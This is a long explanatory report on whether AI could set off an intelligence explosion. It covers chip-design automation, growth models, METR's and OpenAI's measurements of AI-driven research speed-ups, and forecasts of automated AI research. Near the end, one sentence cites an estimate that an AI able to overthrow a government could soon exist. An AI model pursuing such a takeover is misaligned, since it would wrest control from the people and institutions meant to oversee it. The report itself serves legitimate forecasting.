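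Reversible computers could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit by not erasing information, but they need more steps and more space for the same calculation. The limit also applies only to energy, so chip prices could keep falling if factories became cheaper to build and run. In an acceleration lasting a few years, the limit is too far off to matter much, and the cost of silicon, memory and new factories would slow the growth of compute long before computers reached it.

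## Could AI speed up hardware progress as well as software?

Chip makers have long used their own products to design better ones. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips run better design tools, which help engineers design the next chips. This feedback has been weak because people have still done most of the work. If AI systems took over that work, every improvement in chips would also increase the number of AI designers that could be run.

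Revenue from AI can also fund better hardware. A more capable model brings in more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips to train and run an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at AI companies. This feedback loop works even if AI contributes nothing to research, as long as customers keep paying for better models.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, classifies explosions by the feedback that drives them. A software explosion needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs growing chip production as well. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect explosions that involve hardware to start more gradually, but think they could eventually become very fast, even if a software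 explosion never happened.

### How long does each loop take?

A developer can install faster code on its existing chips within days. Designing a new chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), but OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to design Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, and send the plans to the factory. The factory then takes several months to make the first chips, which engineers must then test.

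A new factory takes longer still. TSMC announced its first one in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

A single company with enough money can add computing power faster than that, by renting chips almost at once or filling an existing building with them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Cunningham and colleagues note that a growing AI company can buy more chips without much effect on their price. When the whole industry wants more, prices rise, as chip rents did in 2026. Once chip factories are working at full capacity, one company can get more chips only if others get fewer.

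How quickly a feedback loop drives growth depends on both how long each turn takes and how much it adds. Suppose each turn of the hardware loop triples computing power but takes four years, while each turn of the software loop improves software by only 20 per cent but takes a month. Computing power then grows by 32 per cent a year, while software improves about ninefold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that, once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can build on itself.

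### What has AI done for chips so far?

Google has the longest public record of using AI to design chips. Its AlphaChip system arranges the blocks of circuits on a chip in hours, while people take weeks or months, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Google used these layouts in three successive generations of its AI chip, the TPU. But AlphaChip speeds up only the layout stage, and each chip must still be tested and manufactured.

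AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps the versions that score best in automatic tests. It suggested a change to a TPU circuit, which Google put into a forthcoming chip after checking that the circuit still worked (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also made one of the basic programs used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent. That program probably took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 per cent.

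According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. This is worth a lot of money at Google's size but is small compared with the general growth in compute per dollar. If that growth is 49 per cent a year, compute per dollar improves by 1 per cent about every nine days.

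The savings in engineers' time look much larger. By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, according to Google DeepMind (2026). In two days it also found better rules for which data a small, fast memory should discard when full; similar work had taken a team months. If AI could save that much time at every stage of chip design, research effort would rise enormously, but Google chose to publish these examples because they went well.

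AI agents have also designed whole chips. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Design Conductor 2.0 started from a research paper on a method called TurboQuant and designed a chip to run language models. The Verkor team, which built the system, reported in a paper cited by *CHIA* (2026) that this took 80 hours. But few researchers have tested such systems on AI chips, and a design can pass every available test and still fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. A mistake in a finished chip may take months to fix, while programmers can often correct faulty code the same day.

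The best AI models still do poorly when they have to design AI chips without help. *AIChipBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write a working design and whether they can improve one that already works. An improvement counts only if the new design is correct and at least 5 per cent faster, with at most 2 per cent more circuitry. The score is the product of the two success rates, so an agent that succeeds half the time at each task gets 25 out of 100. The leading models, Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25. They might do much better alongside human engineers, but the result is far from full automation.

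Developers may find it hard to train AI to design chips better, because most real designs stay inside chip companies. Huxiu regards this as the main barrier for newcomers. But developers have a strong reason to try, since the chip industry spends more than $80 billion a year on labour and about 53 per cent of its companies have trouble hiring people who can use advanced design software.

### When do the loops add up to an explosion?

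Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating growth can sustain it together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The full condition uses a matrix of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of these links, must be above 1.

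A simplified version needs only addition. Let the number of AI workers be proportional to software efficiency, compute per dollar and spending on chips. Each doubling of the AI workforce then leads, in the long run, to

*s* × *r*<sub>software</sub> + *c* × *r*<sub>chips</sub> + *e*

further doublings of the workforce. Here *s* and *c* are the shares of software and chip research that AI does, *r* is the returns to research effort in each field, and *e* is the percentage by which spending on chips rises when the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1.

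In one hypothetical case, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of everything else. The value of *r* is 0.8 for software, a low estimate, and 5 for chips, the historical figure. If workers receive about 60 per cent of national income and spending on chips grows in line with output, *e* is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. The total is just above 1, although progress from software alone would slow down. The table compares this case with others.

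| AI does | *r* for chips | From software | From chips | From spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| All software research, half of chip research, 5% of other work | 2.5 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 2.08 |
| 13% of everything | 5 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

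Automating chip research matters so much because its historical returns are high. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing goods and services. In the simplified version, the ratio is about eight, and it falls to about four if *r* for chips is only 2.5, as it may be now that transistor scaling has slowed.

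Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth would become explosive if AI did just 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. The last row of the table is below 1 at that level because the simplified version of their model leaves out some of its links. They also find that automating 8 per cent of tasks would only double the economy's long-run growth rate.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a faster case, which reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years. The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress and assumes that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere. They say that growth only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to become infinite, so the simulation must assume stronger feedback than the 1.08 in the first row. It also leaves out bottlenecks, and they list physical limits on building compute among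 the things that could change whether and how fast an explosion happens.

Automated software researchers could run more experiments once the new chips arrived, a benefit the table also leaves out.

The loops need not all belong to one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that organisations that share their improvements can sustain acceleration together even if none could do so alone. This could be true of an AI developer and a chip designer, with each depending on the other's progress.

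### What if some tasks still need people?

The 13 per cent threshold depends heavily on how easily one task can substitute for another. Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so in chip research, for example, enough extra circuit designs could always make up for a shortage of people to test them.

Suppose instead that σ is 0.5 and AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in chip research. If AI systems do ten times as much work on those tasks, research effort rises by 13 per cent, compared with 35 per cent when σ is 1. If they do a million times as much, effort rises by 15 per cent, compared with a sixfold rise when σ is 1.

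The feedback can also fade as AI improves. At first, 1 per cent more AI work raises research effort by 0.13 per cent, whether σ is 1 or 0.5. After AI has increased its work tenfold, the figure is still 0.13 per cent if σ is 1, but only 0.015 per cent if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, the contribution from chips in the table's last row would drop from 0.65 to 0.07. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and believe such bottlenecks are important.

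They answer that AI can also take over more tasks, and that growth can still become explosive if this happens fast enough. The pace would have to be very high. In the same example, keeping the feedback at its original strength would require AI to do 60 per cent of the tasks by the time its work on each one had grown tenfold, and 94 per cent after a hundredfold rise. A fixed share of 5 or 13 per cent would not be enough. The required shares would be somewhat lower if people moved to the remaining tasks.

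Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how quickly automation spreads. In their model, σ is below 1, so the scarcest tasks act as "weak links" that limit total output. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines already in use had kept improving.

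When Jones and Tonetti project this history forward, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI made the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, they project that incomes would become infinite around 2060. Even in that scenario, incomes explode only when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly expects large gains only once AI can do the vast majority of such tasks.

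Jones and Tonetti admit that their data on automation are rough. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated each year, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". Their projections also assume that AI will spread no faster than automation has in the computer industry. The projections cover the whole economy, but an intelligence explosion could begin even if hairdressers and nurses still worked by hand, as long as people did not hold up the research itself. Weak links in chip research and chip factories therefore matter more to the dispute than weak links across the economy.

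### Factories, machines and electricity

Some of those weak links are physical. A chip factory needs specialised buildings and hundreds of complex machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and ASML relies on specialised suppliers. More designs do not increase the number of machines, and AI systems cannot build or install them without capable robots.

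Electricity is another constraint. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 15 million H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, they would use roughly 20 gigawatts. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If the stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improved by 49 per cent a year, then in about ten years AI would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now. If an intelligence explosion made the stock grow tenfold a year instead, AI would reach that point in less than three years.

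Power companies cannot expand anywhere near that fast today. They need turbines, transformers and transmission lines, and often permits that involve public hearings or lawsuits. Developers can avoid some delays by installing gas turbines beside a data centre, as xAI did in Memphis, but turbine factories also have limited capacity. Cunningham and colleagues say that power and capital could limit compute, and warn that political and regulatory restrictions could slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

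In the very long run, hardware has far more room to grow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software, chip technology and chip production together could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. Software might provide 6 to 16 of these, the range that Forethought assumes in its model of a software explosion. Conventional chips could become about 500 times as energy-efficient before reaching a realistic minimum, which adds nearly 3 factors of ten. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power roughly eight million times as much computing as in early 2026 at the same efficiency, which adds almost 7 more. Expanding that far would mean covering the planet with solar panels, so we can't infer much from these limits about the first years of an explosion.

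AI could improve hardware sooner by getting more out of existing factories. Better chip designs don't require new factories, and a factory that produces fewer defective chips can sell more from the same number of wafers. But if a new factory still took as long to build as TSMC's did in Arizona, an intelligence explosion that began in early 2027 would have to rely on already planned factories until mid-2031.

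## How strong is the feedback from AI to AI research in 2026?

Every improvement in AI systems now adds to the research effort at the leading companies. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that this feedback was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI released data showing an even steeper change. These findings can all be true, because feedback can speed up research a good deal and still be too weak to keep it accelerating.

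### From better algorithms to more research

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

*r* × *k* × *u* > 1

where *r* is the returns to research effort. The number *k* is how many index points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. The fraction *u* is how much one more index point adds to research effort.

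They set *r* to 1, with efficiency and effort both tripling every year. They set *k* to 6.5, the rate at which the index has risen with training compute across past models, because they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Nobody has measured *u*, so they calculated the threshold it would have to reach. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each additional index point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

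The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by only 48 per cent, and people and compute would have to supply the rest of the increase needed to keep up the pace.

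The even spread is a strong assumption. Suppose research effort rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, then to four times the original level over the last six. Each of the first ten points would add about 4 per cent and each of the last six about 16 per cent, which is above the threshold, although the average is still 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

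### What happens if the inputs change

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve and how fast research effort grows, and neither rate is well known. The table holds *k* at 6.5. Its last column gives the total gain in research effort needed to meet the condition over 16 index points, which can be compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

| Efficiency each year | Effort each year | *r* | Gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
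|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 0.8 | 20% | 26-fold |
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.6 | 10% | 4.8-fold |

Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If that is right and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough, and the paper's conclusion would reverse.

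But research effort may also be growing faster than before. Suppose that running AI researchers takes a tenth of a company's research spending, and that the amount of AI work grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples. Total effort then grows 4.3-fold, and the reported gain falls slightly short even with tenfold growth in efficiency. The assumption of 100-fold growth is less extreme than it looks, because OpenAI's share of research compute devoted to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

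*k* could be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past algorithmic progress helped mainly in larger training runs, so a better algorithm may be less useful than an equivalent increase in compute. If a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency added only four points instead of 6.5, the threshold would rise from 15 to 25 per cent.

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9 per cent a point, and with *r* at 1, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads in the long run to another 0.56 per cent through extra research effort. That leads to a further 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.3 per cent. If staff and experimental compute kept growing at a steady rate, algorithmic progress would accelerate until it was about 2.3 times as fast as it would have been without the feedback, and then continue at that pace.

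### Are researchers really four times as productive?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from people judging their own productivity, which they do poorly. METR (2026) had criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, included in the company's February risk report. It also cited its own previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's broader survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

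Even if the answers are accurate, staff who get four times as much done do not quadruple research effort, because effort also includes experimental compute. With labour's weight at 41 per cent, the figure for OpenAI in 2024, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.8-fold. Spread over 16 points, that is less than 4 per cent a point. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, and someone who saves hours on code may still have to wait for an experiment or decide what to try next.

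The amount of code produced is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much approved code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve (Kwa 2026). This follows in every model Kwa tried, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. To illustrate, suppose that output depends on code and on all other work, with code having a weight of one third. Multiplying the code by eight and leaving the rest unchanged multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. The assumption about the value of each line is the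 weak point, since AI systems can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Direct comparisons of AI and human researchers have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of decisions in AI research in which Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI report that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often failed at complicated debugging. A fourfold gain across all research is hard to reconcile with these results, because the tasks AI still does poorly would take up a growing share of researchers' time.

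### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam is much more pessimistic about the feedback. In the September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he writes that the loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He argues that keeping up the pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to offset the growing difficulty of research and keep progress from slowing down. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that he could be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

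Naam's essay cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues in its chart of the loop's strength. With their inputs, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so it would need to be only 1.8 times as strong to reach 1. This gap is smaller than Naam's, but the model can produce one as large with other inputs that their paper discusses.

One of these is the cost of running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use older research by Epoch AI to estimate that one more index point is worth as much to a company as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If AI workers were the only input to research, a point would add 15 to 30 per cent to research effort, enough to reach the threshold. But companies also pay for people and experiments. If AI workers account for 10 per cent of research spending, and companies spend their money efficiently, one more point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent. The loop would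 then need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to reach the threshold, the same range that Naam gives.

Discounting the survey gives a similar result. If AI has doubled researchers' productivity instead of quadrupling it, and labour has a weight of 41 per cent, the gain is 1.8 per cent a point and the loop falls short by a factor of almost nine. With a fourfold gain and the same weight, it falls short by a factor of about four. So the disagreement is more about how much AI work counts in research than about the model, and Naam's range is at least as defensible as the paper's 9 per cent, which is based on an admittedly inflated survey answer with no discount applied.

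Both figures will probably be out of date soon. The share of research spending that goes on AI workers appears to be rising fast. If it reached 50 per cent, the same calculation would put the strength of the loop between 0.49 and 0.98, with the upper end just below the threshold. The estimate of what an index point is worth is based on a 2023 study of much weaker models.

Observers can also check a strength of one tenth to one fifth, because it implies that progress would be only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without the feedback. The inputs that Cunningham and colleagues use imply 2.3 times. Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, and considerably more evidence was available two months later.

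### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and whether AI was the reason. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

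The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds about as much uncertainty as the data.

The ratio drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

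Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also makes it difficult to see only a single jump with the arrival of Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, which is a possible reading of the public models alone. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

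METR, a non-profit funded by donations, took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. Because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, the published index scores are only part of the case, and METR warns that much of the hidden evidence is also open to several interpretations.

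Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

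### OpenAI's falling loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a different kind of measurement, how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code that they did not see in training. Base models are models that have been through pre-training only. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to adopt this as a common measure of progress.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the typical probability given to the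 correct next piece is 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, the decline should slow, because each further multiplication of compute removes less loss.

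Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the data conclusively show pre-training is still yielding improvements. The data do support this, but the figure of seven is much less certain because the steep part of the curve covers only about nine months. Earlier progress was also uneven. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the slow line's rate. Fitting a line through one big drop and a long lull makes the next big drop look unprecedented, and another lull could follow.

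A loss that falls seven times as fast also doesn't mean that research is seven times as productive. A larger training run, better data and better algorithms all lower the loss, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Training on more code also makes a model better at predicting code, but not necessarily at anything else.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the pace since February, or about three years at the earlier pace.

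### AI, people or computing power?

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth of training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Taken literally, METR's figures mean that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, and people and other causes have added the rest. That is well above the 1.25 that a feedback loop of Naam's strength could produce. It fits better with the 2.3 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, especially since the full effect of any feedback takes time to build up. With the lower ratio of 1.4, however, AI would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast, close to the top of Naam's range.

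How experimental compute is counted makes a similar difference. Tadepalli counts the researchers' extra compute separately and puts AI's share below half, which leaves AI with a speed-up of at most 1.45. An estimate of what AI has changed at Anthropic can reasonably include compute that the company supplied because its researchers had become more productive. But only the smaller figure applies to a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, where no extra compute would be available.

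Nobody has published a similar breakdown for OpenAI, but the timing gives some evidence of AI's contribution. The loss began to fall faster in February 2026, near the beginning of the six months in which OpenAI's use of AI for research coding grew 100-fold. Because developing and training a model takes months, that growth could not have contributed much to the first models after the change, though it may have contributed a good deal to later ones.

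People can also cause such accelerations without much help from AI. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, according to Epoch AI. Human researchers still did most of the work when companies introduced these models. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares recent progress with a period that already includes the first reasoning models, so the switch to reasoning models cannot explain all of the acceleration. The switch does not affect OpenAI's figures, because writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a base model's loss.

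### Narrow and broad capabilities

All of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The capability indices combine benchmark scores, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and OpenAI measured code prediction. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which determine what AI can do in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities probably include much of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Broad capabilities include learning efficiently in unfamiliar settings and qualities such as judgement or vision, which are hard to score.

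The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. If AI systems get better at finding more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms make them better at finding the next ones, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate even while broad capabilities advance at their old pace. For example, broad capabilities would keep their old pace if efficiency began to grow twice as fast but each gain in efficiency added only half as much to them as before. Each gain could add less if there were a shortage of data about messier kinds of work.

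An acceleration of this kind would still be visible outside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to bring solutions to old problems in mathematics, and perhaps new materials found through computational chemistry, while progress elsewhere stays sluggish. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration of broad capabilities. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that description, but a general acceleration would also produce such results early on, because tasks that computers can check are the easiest to train for.

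AI research may require broad capabilities at some point. AI systems that excel at making training cheaper may be much worse at inventing a new approach to training, in which case the feedback loop would weaken once the easier improvements ran out. But progress on narrow tasks could also lead to broader capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that tries only to raise its benchmark scores but discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates the model while people are using it. Such a model could learn the messier skills while in use.

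## What does each side predict?

Forecasters describe the future pace of AI in different units, but most of their figures convert into years of progress per calendar year. A value of 3 means that AI makes as much progress in one year as it did in three typical recent years. The baselines differ somewhat, since Forethought measures software progress against 2020 to 2024 and Chan and colleagues use the pace of 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since 2025, so part of a threefold speed-up on the older baseline may already have happened.

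### Forecasts of an explosion

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden published the most detailed forecast, a model for Forethought, in August 2025. It starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays fixed. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. In the model, the returns to research effort, *r*, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after an allowance for scarce experimental compute. There is about a 60 per cent chance that progress keeps accelerating after the first jump. Growth ends when software reaches an assumed limit, 6 to 16 factors of ten above its starting level.

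Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute. On fixed chips, three years' worth of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years' worth of overall progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 40 and 10 per cent. They rule out 30 years' worth of progress in one year unless researchers find a radically different approach to AI.

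The one-year results depend heavily on the first jump. The simulation draws the jump's size at random, with every doubling between 2 and 32 equally likely, so 60 per cent of the draws are above 6 and 17 per cent are above 20. If software progress stayed at that initial speed, the chances of three and ten years of progress in one year would be 60 and 17 per cent, almost the same as in the full model. Feedback matters more for short bursts. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21 per cent instead of 40, and no simulated company would make ten years of progress that quickly.

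The evidence for the size of the first jump is thin. Five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, and their answers ranged from twofold to twentyfold, with an average of fivefold. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average rose to 14-fold. The model sets σ at 1 for labour and experimental compute. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were equal, software would improve at most twice as fast, which would be just enough to make up for the missing growth in compute.

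Chan and colleagues leave out the first jump and start from today's pace. They calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The timing depends on how fast software is improving at the start. With their illustrative λ and β, progress becomes ten times as fast after about two years if algorithmic efficiency initially triples every year, and after one year if it initially grows tenfold every year.

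Most of the gain in this forecast comes late. With the same λ and β, the first year and a half brings about four years' worth of software progress. Growth in the model becomes infinite only two months later, so the equation soon stops being useful for forecasting.

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is based more on AI's recent achievements in mathematics. In a November 2026 essay, Patel predicted that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Patel also expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said this was most of a decade away. Patel later predicted that automated research would compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so this would be about six times the earlier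 pace.

Patel argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. AI systems solve well-defined problems by persisting and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and do not need to understand why. The Transformer is one example. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

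The comparison with mathematics is weaker on cost, because checking a proof by computer costs far less than testing a training method.

### When would it begin?

Forethought's probabilities and the calculation by Chan and colleagues both start from full automation, so neither gives a date for it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts that date separately. Its milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

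METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. It implies that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trends in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods counts for less because several use the same METR estimate and most of the others extrapolate from Anthropic's own figures. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

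Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to grow if AI accounted for all of the doubling in the pace of progress. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research labour must grow by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. If the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year.

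Others who expect an explosion are less confident about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the normal expectation. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

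### Forecasts of fast progress without an explosion

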